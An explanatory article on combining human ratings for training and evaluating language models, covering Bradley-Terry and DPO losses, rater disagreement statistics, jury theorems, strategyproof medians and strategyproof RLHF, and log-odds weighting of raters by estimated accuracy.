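# Weighting human feedback by demonstrated rater reliability

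## Human ratings of AI output and the problem of combining them

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A rater is anyone who judges AI output or answers questions about it. For example, a rater might pick the better of two answers to a medical question, or mark a summary as accurate or inaccurate. Developers use these judgments to train models and to measure how good a finished model is. Raters often disagree, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, the formula that turns many judgments into one label, score or training signal. The usual rule counts everyone equally. The alternative is to give each rater a weight, or share of influence over the combined result, based on the reliability they have shown. Reliability means how often, or how closely, a rater's judgments match the truth or the standard that the system should serve.

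### From a comparison to a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text, but predicting text well does not by itself make it follow instructions or avoid harm. The best-known remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard sequence. The model writes two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x (the user's question or instruction), and a rater picks one. The developer uses many such picks to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r(x, y). Developers usually make the reward model from a language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes adding a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number.

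The link between scores and picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that the rater picks the first answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer scores one point higher, and 95% when it scores three points higher.

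Training the reward model means adjusting it until the picks that raters actually made look probable. With y_w for the winning answer and y_l for the losing one, the developer minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for moving far from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble the ones raters saw.

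Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. For any reward function, the best language model under that penalty has a known form. Turning the formula round expresses the reward through the language model itself: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In this expression π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. The extra term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, which leaves the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), again averaged over all pairs:

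$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

This loss falls as the model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to where it started.

None of these formulas has a symbol for the rater. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the method assumes everyone's preferences reflect one true reward function plus noise. If the raters want different things, training still combines their wishes, but by a rule nobody chose.

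A developer can treat raters differently when combining several votes on a pair into one label, or later, by multiplying each pair's term in the loss by some number. If five raters split three to two on a pair and the developer trains on all five votes, the loss is smallest when the predicted chance for the favourite is 60%, a score gap of 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, just as it would after a unanimous vote. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use both methods. They infer each rater's reliability, choose the label accordingly, and reduce the loss on pairs where the reliable raters split. The reduction is mild, since an evenly split pair still keeps a multiplier of one half under their formula.

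### How much raters disagree

How often raters agree depends heavily on the question. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, any two experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, but they were checking computed values, required fields and formatting rules, and few rating jobs are like that.

Raw agreement can also mislead, because raters sometimes agree by chance. Two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marking answers to clinical questions agreed on correctness 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. In *JHealthBench-L*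 (2026), a Japanese version of the medical test HealthBench, pairs of physicians judged whether a model's answer met each item on a list of criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of items, where chance would have given about 50%, so kappa was 0.51. Experts can disagree even when they take their time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), industry professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations. They averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time.

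The problem is worse for open-ended preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two public datasets and found real disagreement about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of disputed pairs they read, the most common cause was disagreement about how long and detailed an answer should be. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of the disputes, respectively. Training the reward models on every vote instead of the majority label helped little, as they still favoured one answer in disputed pairs about as firmly as in undisputed ones.

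Published kappas for preference data are often much higher than this because the data has been filtered. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured a kappa of 0.489 on the raw votes. They then kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used a similar procedure with more than 6,400 raters and reported 0.89. These higher figures measure agreement only among the votes that were kept. The filtering is also a crude weighting scheme, since a vote counts in full or not at all depending on whether two other people voted similarly.

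Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that individual raters gave to pairs of very similar items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure is somewhat inflated because some of the paired prompts differed in how harmful they were. Among equivalent prompts, it was about 29%. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

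It is harder to establish how many labels are wrong, because there are no correct answers to compare them with. In an early attempt, *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked Anthropic's widely used preference dataset against eight high-scoring reward models. For about 26% of the labels, three or fewer of the eight models agreed with the human. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 39% of the labels in the same dataset, 48% in a collection drawn from online forums, and under 4% in the original HelpSteer data. The two estimates for Anthropic's dataset differ by 13 percentage points, which gives a rough idea of how uncertain each one is.

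Weighting raters by reliability assumes that unreliability is partly a trait of the rater. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was particular to the case. Dropping the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. These results don't rule out weighting, because the 2.4% mostly reflects how lenient each physician is. Two physicians who each pass 77% of answers could differ greatly in whether they pass the right ones, and this analysis would not detect it.

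### Facts, forecasts and preferences

What counts as reliable depends on what the rater is judging. When somebody could check the answer today, such as whether a program runs or a quoted dose is correct, reliability is accuracy, the share of questions the rater gets right. Overall accuracy can still hide systematic errors. Physicians marked 77% of the HealthBench criteria as met, so a rater who always ticked "met" without reading would match a typical label about three times in four but miss every criterion that was not met. Some methods therefore track a rater's accuracy separately for each true answer.

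Some ratings are forecasts, which can only be checked later. For example, a rater might estimate the probability that a piece of AI-written code will need repair within three months. A single outcome is weak evidence of the rater's reliability, since a 70% forecast is not wrong just because the event does not happen. Over many forecasts, though, events that a reliable rater puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time, and the forecasts should separate likely events from unlikely ones. Any weight based on these outcomes has to wait until they are known.

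Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. Rater reliability then has to be judged by some other standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater might have. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a reliable rater is one who agrees with the designers. OpenAI worked roughly this way in 2022, when it tended to turn away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Raters may instead supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Coyne places Anthropic in this category. In 2022 it let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few for very poor work. Finally, raters may have authority as a representative sample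 of the public whose wishes ought to count.

Weighting by reliability makes sense for the first two roles, though a community's views include those of its minorities. It makes very little sense for the third, because a citizen cannot be inaccurate about their own vote. Many rating jobs combine these roles. For example, the graders in *GDPval* considered layout and style along with correctness. Coyne advises splitting such jobs into separate questions, which would let a developer weight raters' judgments of correctness but not their tastes.

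### Paying raters, weighting them and removing them

A developer who has scored raters for reliability can use the scores to set their pay, weight their ratings, or decide whom to drop. A score that is safe to use for setting pay can be unsafe for weighting ratings, though people often discuss these uses as if they were interchangeable.

Suppose that honest answers earn the highest score on average. If the score only sets pay, a rater who cares about money answers honestly. A rater with other motives may still lie, but the lie costs them wages and carries one ordinary vote. As a weight, the same score hands out influence over what the model will do, and some people want that influence for its own sake: a company whose products the model might recommend, say, or a political campaign. Such a rater's payoff is roughly

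$$\text{payoff} = \text{pay} + b \times P(\text{the result goes the rater's way})$$

where b is what the result is worth to them. The argument for honesty assumed that b was zero. When b is large, honest work on routine questions becomes an investment. The rater answers a hundred of them carefully, gains weight, and spends it on the one question that matters to their employer. Skill makes this worse, because a more accurate rater has more weight to spend.

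A second difficulty arises even for raters with no stake in any particular answer. Weights are shares of a fixed total, so one rater's good score reduces the others' influence, and each rater gains by making colleagues look bad. Pay need not have this effect, because it doesn't have to come from a fixed total. In a panel of more than a few people, a forecaster who wants the largest share of the total score also does best to shift their stated probabilities toward outcomes on which everyone else would score poorly.

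Removing a rater is the same as giving that rater a weight of zero. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the vendor discarded ratings from people it did not trust or who kept disagreeing with others. Together with extra reviews, this raised agreement on helpfulness (kappa) from 0.465 to 0.706. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing dissenters increases agreement even if they were right. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, because those raters had been more lenient. Nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

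### What a weighting method has to withstand

Raters can go wrong in at least five ways, and a method that copes with one may fail badly on another.

- Honest error: the rater tries and gets it wrong. Such mistakes tend to cancel out across raters, unless everyone finds the same wrong answer persuasive.
- Low effort: the rater guesses, or borrows a cheap signal, an answer that takes no work and that others can get too. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), the researchers paid one cent per comparison. Earning 15 dollars an hour at that rate means judging a pair of answers every 2.4 seconds. The HelpSteer3 project forbade its raters to use language models, and with reason: raters who all copy the same chatbot will agree with one another and look reliable.
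- Strategic misreporting: the rater knows the answer and gives a different one, for reward or for influence.
- Collusion: several raters coordinate their reports. This is a particular danger for any method that treats agreement as a sign of quality.
- Fake accounts: one person runs many of them, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A limit on the weight of each account does little against someone who can open another hundred.

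In a simple example, five raters answer yes-or-no questions about AI output, such as whether a summary is accurate. One rater is right 80% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. These rates are the same whether the true answer is yes or no, and the raters' mistakes are independent. If all five votes count equally, whether the panel is more accurate than the strongest rater alone depends on how often the other four outvote that rater's correct answers and how often they outvote the wrong ones.

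## Counting every rater equally: majority, mean and median

In the five-rater panel, the strongest rater is outvoted only when at least three of the other four disagree. The others overrule that rater's correct answer on 14.3% of questions and wrong answer on 9.5%. An equal vote is therefore right on 80 − 14.3 + 9.5 = 75.2% of questions, compared with 80% for the strongest rater alone, so the developer would do better to ask only that rater.

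That is an awkward result for majority voting, which has a famous theorem in its favour. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Every rater has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Then the chance that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of raters n, and it approaches certainty as n grows. The chance is

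$$R_n(p) = \sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

If five raters are each right 70% of the time, exactly three are right 30.9% of the time, four 36.0% and all five 16.8%, so the majority is right 83.7% of the time. With 25 such raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The theorem reverses when each rater is right less than half the time, and adding raters then makes the majority less accurate. Five raters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

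The panel meets the two most commonly quoted conditions, better-than-chance accuracy and independence, but not the lesser-known requirement that all raters be equally accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, unequal ability is the main threat to the claim that larger groups decide better. Adding a weaker rater lowers the group's average accuracy but also gives it another chance to overrule a mistake, and either effect can be larger. Adding two 60% raters to the 80% rater cuts accuracy to 74.4%. Accuracy then rises slowly, to 75.2% with four added raters and 79.4% with ten. The equal vote needs twelve to become more accurate than the strong rater alone, at 80.6%.

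### Errors that raters share

Independence is harder to achieve than it sounds, because even raters who never meet read the same instructions, consult the same websites and are misled by the same confident tone.

Suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time on four questions in five, and 30% of the time on the rest, where a wrong answer is very persuasive. Each rater is then right 70% of the time overall. Within each kind of question, their mistakes are independent. The majority is right on 94.2% of the ordinary questions and 16.3% of the misleading ones, or 78.6% overall, compared with 83.7% if mistakes were independent across all questions. With 13 raters, the majority is right 80.7% of the time. Adding raters beyond 13 slightly lowers accuracy, because they add almost nothing on the ordinary questions and make the wrong answer more certain to win on the misleading ones. A panel of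 thousands would be right 80% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result that, as the panel grows, the majority's error rate tends to the share of situations in which a rater is more likely to be wrong than right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two conditions are almost never justified together. Raters' mistakes are independent only if everything that influences them all is held fixed, including any misleading evidence. But with misleading evidence held fixed, raters are worse than chance on that question. Dietrich and Spiekermann's own version of the theorem lets accuracy vary from question to question, as long as an accuracy of, say, 70% is at least as common as one of 30%, and likewise for every other pair equally far above and below 50%. Under this weaker condition, larger groups are still more accurate, but their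 accuracy levels off below 100%. The example above violates even this condition, which is why the panel's accuracy can fall as it grows.

A common way to measure the damage uses the average correlation ρ between raters' errors. The vote share of n correlated raters fluctuates about as much as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters are worth about ten. This is a statement about fluctuation, though, and accuracy also depends on how the errors come to be shared. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a group that copies a single common vote with probability ρ and otherwise votes independently, so that its majority is right with probability ρp + (1 − ρ)Rₙ(p). The misleading-question example has a correlation of 0.19 and a ceiling of 80% for very large panels. A copying group with the same correlation and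 the same 70% raters has a ceiling of 94%.

The best measurements come from AI judges, which are language models used as raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. By the formula above, the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, while the figures for human raters on this and two similar datasets ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

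Combining raters can help even when their errors are correlated. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each configuration alone. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a different model helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

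Shared errors also limit how much weighting can help. Weighting Kohli's judges by accuracy, or by a statistical estimate of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges erred independently, even when the weighting method was given the correct answers. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that if errors correlate whichever answer is correct, any rule that uses only the votes will still make some errors, no matter how large the committee is.

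### Exaggerated scores

In many rating jobs, raters give a score instead of a yes or no. Suppose five raters honestly put an answer at 60, 62, 65, 68 and 70 out of 100. The mean is 65, and so is the median, the middle score. The fifth rater wants the result to be 70. If the developer takes the mean, this rater can get 70 by reporting 95. If the others see this coming, they will exaggerate too, and the scores will soon be a poor measure of the answer's quality.

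If the fifth rater reports 95, the median is still 65. The rater can move it only by reporting less than 65, which pushes it further from 70. The same is true of any rater with single-peaked preferences, meaning one who has a single favourite result and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction. A rater who wants a result above the median gains nothing by exaggerating upward and can only lose by reporting below the median. The reverse applies to a rater who wants a lower result, and a rater whose favourite is the median already has it. The median is therefore strategyproof, which means that a rater can do no better than to report honestly, whatever the others report.

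With an even number of raters, the developer must decide in advance whether to use the lower or the upper of the two middle scores, because averaging them would again let a rater gain by exaggerating. For example, if two raters want 40 and 60, the second can report 80 to bring the average to 60. The guarantee also covers only one rater acting alone, since any three of the five can together put the median wherever they like. It also assumes that raters care only about the current result. When they compete for influence over later results, raters can gain by being dishonest even under the median. The same problem arises with reputations.

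This protection can make the median less precise than the mean when raters are honest. If their errors follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more raters for the same precision. The median also ignores how strongly raters feel, so a large minority with a great deal at stake may have no effect on it.

On a yes-or-no question, the median vote (counting yes as 1 and no as 0) is the majority's answer, so majority voting is strategyproof too. But a rater who only wants the group to be right may have a reason to vote against their own judgment. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe eleven jurors who each have private evidence of guilt. A juror's vote matters only if the other ten split five to five. The juror's own evidence then makes the count six to five for guilt, which is too narrow a margin to convict, so the juror votes to acquit. If everyone reasons like this, the jury frees a defendant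 whom all eleven think guilty. Dietrich and Spiekermann doubt that many people vote this way, because even a slight wish to vote truthfully outweighs the tiny chance of casting the deciding vote.

### Three or more options

The median works only when the options lie on a line. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that strategyproofness is severely limited when voters may rank the options in any order. Their theorem covers voting rules that pick one winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets their way or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

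Suppose nine raters choose the best of three answers, and the answer with the most votes wins. Four vote for A, four for B, and the ninth prefers C, then B, then A. An honest vote for C leaves A and B tied, to be decided by a coin toss, so the ninth rater does better by voting for B, which then wins. The theorem implies that other ways of counting the votes can change when raters have a reason to vote dishonestly, but cannot remove that reason altogether.

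### One strategic rater in preference training

A language model has far more than three possible answers to most prompts. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out what that means for preference training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, k raters each compare n pairs of answers. Each answer has d known features, such as accuracy or humour. A rater multiplies each feature by a private weight, and the sum is the answer's value to that rater. These private weights represent the rater's tastes and are separate from the rater's weight in the vote. An honest rater picks answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula using their true tastes, while a strategic rater picks as if they had different ones. The developer wants the policy (the trained model's way of choosing answers) that gives the raters the highest total value.

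One strategic rater can ruin the result if the developer estimates everyone's tastes and maximises total value. Their example, with numbers filled in, has ten raters who care only about accuracy, each with a strength of 0.1, and an eleventh who cares only about humour, with a strength of 1. Answer A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on everything else. Answer B scores 0.01 on humour and 0.99995 on something nobody cares about, such as the number of semicolons. If everyone is honest, A wins by 0.9999 to 0.01. But the eleventh rater gets nothing from A, so they pretend to care only about semicolons, with a strength of 1. B then appears to be worth 0.99995 and wins. The eleventh rater gains 0.01, while the true total value falls by 99%.

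The Bradley-Terry formula estimates these strengths from raters' choices, so a rater who nearly always chooses the answer with more semicolons appears to care a great deal about semicolons. The trick works in the example because the honest raters' preferences are mild enough for one person to outweigh all ten of them.

Demanding full strategyproofness can do just as much harm. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof training method would give a strategyproof voting rule, so by Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem it must either follow one fixed rater or always choose from the same two answers. Both of those answers may be bad. To see the problem with following one rater, suppose there are ten. Answer A is worth 1 to the fixed rater and almost nothing to the other nine, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the fixed rater and 1 to each of the others. The method picks A, for a total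 of about 1, when B would have given 9.99. With k raters, the policy can therefore be about k times worse than the best one.

Picking one rater at random to decide doesn't help in the worst case. Ten raters might each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. A random pick would then yield a total value of 1, while the shared second choice would yield 9.9.

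### The pessimistic median

To get round this, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's tastes from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, draw the set of tastes that the comparisons cannot rule out. More comparisons make the set smaller.
3. Take the median across raters, feature by feature, for every combination of tastes in those sets. This gives a set of possible medians.
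4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

The key assumption is that the model can raise or lower each feature of its answers independently. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median taste for it is positive, and to its minimum if the median is negative. A rater who likes humour can change the sign of the median on humour only by pretending to dislike it, which could only make the answers less humorous, so raters never gain by lying.

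This argument is exact if the developer knows the tastes that raters report. In practice the developer estimates them from noisy picks, and an estimation error may flip a sign that a well-chosen lie would have kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that rater i can gain by lying is

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant and κᵢ is smaller when rater i's comparisons cover more of the behaviour the model could adopt. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the bound. Ordinary guarantees for this kind of training need good coverage only of the best policy. Here a lie could lead the model almost anywhere, so the comparisons have to cover everything.

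If the raters are honest, the policy's shortfall from the best average value is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where κ* is the coverage figure for the best policy alone, taken from the rater whose comparisons cover it worst. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second. To keep the second from growing, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs roughly four times as many comparisons from each of them.

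These guarantees also assume that tastes are linear in features the developer knows, that those features are independent, that picks follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that a liar sticks to one set of false tastes instead of choosing which individual labels to flip. Independence is probably the hardest to accept, since a more detailed answer is usually longer as well. The first term of the bound also relies on a lemma that the median taste of many raters lies close to their mean taste, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of lopsided ones. If 60% of raters like a feature with strength 1 and 40% dislike it with strength 3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, however many raters there are.

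The worst case may also be rare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's behaviour as a long list of choices between two answers and lets people vote on each one. This is strategyproof as long as an extra vote for an answer never counts against it. One such rule follows the choice of a randomly picked person on each question. In theory it can do arbitrarily badly, because it may let a majority's mild preference override a minority's intense one. But it lost only a limited part of the achievable value on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The paper also shows that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a rule of this kind as each person's picks become perfectly consistent, provided that the training questions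 match those the model later faces.

### The case for equal votes

Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantee also holds for unequal votes if the designer fixes the weights before anyone reports. Weights that depend on a rater's record break this condition, because each report can change the rater's later weight. With equal votes, raters have no record to build up and exploit. However, equal votes are vulnerable to fake accounts, because they favour whoever runs the most accounts.

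Equal votes also spread power among the raters. A briber needs 51 of 101 equal raters to guarantee control of the panel, but only three if those three hold most of the weight. Training on pooled comparisons doesn't weight raters equally, though, because a rater who compares 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of one who compares 100. The company also influences the result by choosing whom to hire.

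Legitimacy matters most when raters stand in for the public. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge political questions better than others. He still rejects rule by the competent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt and the people left out could fairly object. Conitzer and colleagues argue, more practically, that input from a broader group should win an AI system wider acceptance. Neither argument has much force when raters are judging whether a quoted dose is correct.

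Even on plain questions of fact, equal votes have the advantage of needing no estimates of anyone's accuracy, which are often poor. If each member of the five-rater panel answered ten test questions, then more than half the time at least one of the 60% raters would get eight or more right and look as good as the 80% rater. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that simple majority is the best possible rule when raters are equally accurate and neither answer is more likely or easier to recognise than the other. When raters' accuracies differ and the developer knows them, the best rule gives each rater a weight based on the logarithm of their odds of being right.

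## Weighting raters whose accuracy is known

A yes from a rater who is right 80% of the time is better evidence than a yes from one who is right 60% of the time. To work out how much better, suppose that yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. Each rater i is right with a known probability pᵢ, whichever answer is true, and the raters' mistakes are independent. If the true answer is yes, the chance of seeing a particular set of votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who voted yes and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who voted no. If the true answer is no, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ swap places. Dividing one chance by the other gives the odds that the answer is yes:

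$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\prod_{i\text{ voted yes}}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\text{ voted no}}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into a sum. Each yes adds a weight to the total and each no subtracts one, where the weight is

$$w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The developer answers yes if the total is positive. No other rule based on the same votes can be right more often, because this one picks the more likely answer for every possible set of votes. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982).

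In the five-rater panel, the 80% rater gets a weight of ln 4 = 1.386 and each 60% rater gets ln 1.5 = 0.405. Three of the weaker raters have a combined weight of 1.216, which is not enough to overrule the strong rater, but all four have 1.622, which is. They overrule a correct answer from the strong rater on 2.0% of all questions and a wrong one on 2.6%, so the weighted panel is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 75.2% for an equal vote and 80% for the strong rater alone.

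The total also shows how confident to be in the answer. When all five raters agree, their answer is right 95% of the time. When the four weaker raters overrule the strong one, they are right only 56% of the time, so a developer might prefer to drop that question or send it to someone else.

The gain is larger when there are several good raters. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers a group in which two people are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. A vote with equal weights is right 87.7% of the time, and log-odds weights raise this to 92.7%. With these weights, the two more accurate people decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they don't.

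A rater's weight depends only on that rater's own accuracy, but how much influence that weight gives the rater also depends on how accurate the other raters are. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three people have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, and the best rule is to always follow the third person. If the first person improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, even though the other two people's accuracy hasn't changed.

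If one answer is more common than the other, the total should start at the logarithm of the more common answer's odds instead of at zero. For example, if nine in ten summaries are accurate, the total starts at ln 9 = 2.197. An "inaccurate" vote from the 80% rater would then not be enough to reject a summary if the other four raters split evenly.

### Raters who are worse than chance, and raters who err together

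A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30% of the time gets −0.847, so that person's yes counts as evidence for no. This rater, who may have read the scale backwards, is as informative as someone who is right 70% of the time. But a negative weight helps only while the rater stays wrong more often than right. If a supervisor corrects the misreading, or if the rater was voting backwards on purpose and stops, the formula starts reversing good answers. Setting negative weights to zero loses some information but avoids this risk.

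Shared errors do more damage. If the four weaker raters all copy the same chatbot, and it is right 60% of the time, they always agree and always overrule the strong rater, so the panel's accuracy falls to 60%. Shapley and Grofman suggest combining each group of raters who err together into a single judgment, weighted by its own accuracy. Here the four copied votes would count as one vote with a weight of 0.405, the strong rater would decide every question, and accuracy would return to 80%. To do this, the developer has to know who is copying whom.

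### How concentrated the weights are

The usual measure of concentration is the effective number of raters. To calculate it, scale the weights so that they add up to 1, then divide one by the sum of their squares. Five equal votes give an effective number of 5, and a panel in which one rater has all the weight gives 1. In the weighted panel, the strong rater has 46.1% of the total and the others have 13.5% each:

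$$\frac{1}{0.461^2+4\times0.135^2}\approx3.5$$

This measures only how the weights are spread, unlike Kohli's count of independent votes, which reflected shared mistakes.

It can also understate one rater's power. If the strong rater switched their vote, the panel's answer would change on 84% of questions, whereas a weaker rater could change it on only 9%. With equal votes, each rater could change it on about a third.

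### When accuracy has to be estimated

In practice, a developer has to estimate accuracy from gold questions, which are questions whose answers the organiser already knows. If a rater with accuracy p answers m of them, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its error) is √(p(1 − p)/m). After 20 questions, that is 8.9 percentage points for an 80% rater. The corresponding error in the weight is roughly

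$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}$$

or 0.56, on a weight of 1.386. An estimate one standard error too low gives a weight of 0.90, and one that is equally far too high gives 2.08. For a 60% rater the error is 0.46, which is larger than the weight itself. Each 60% rater has a 13% chance of getting fewer than ten questions right and receiving a negative weight, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the four is 42%.

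Some of this error is harmless, because different weights can produce the same decisions. In the panel, any weight for the strong rater between two and four times that of the others gives the optimal rule. Suppose the developer knows that the others are right 60% of the time and has to estimate only the strong rater's accuracy, from 20 gold questions. Half the time, the strong rater scores 14, 15 or 16, which leads to the optimal rule. A higher score, which has a 41% chance, lets the strong rater decide every case alone, and a lower one returns the panel to an equal vote. On average the panel is right 79.9% of the time, so having to estimate a single number eliminates the half-point advantage over asking only the strong rater.

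Perfect scores cause a separate problem. An 80% rater has an 11% chance of answering ten gold questions without a mistake, and the formula then gives an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show how to avoid this. The developer starts with a belief about how accurate raters tend to be, in the form of α imaginary correct answers and β imaginary wrong ones. If the rater then gets k of m gold questions right, the best weight is

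$$\ln\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+m-k}$$

With α = β = 1, a rater who answers ten out of ten gold questions correctly gets a weight of 2.40. Berend and Kontorovich tested this formula on simulated panels of five whose accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. It did better than the alternatives at every number of gold questions, as expected, because the starting belief matched the simulated accuracies. Putting raw scores into the log-odds formula did worse than using the score minus one half as the weight until each rater had answered about 60 questions. In another simulation, with accuracies chosen to favour the log-odds formula, about 13 questions were enough.

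### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have met the same difficulty when combining forecasts of inflation or growth. In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) defines the puzzle as the repeated finding that simple combinations of forecasts beat sophisticated ones that adapt to past performance. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes the same pattern.

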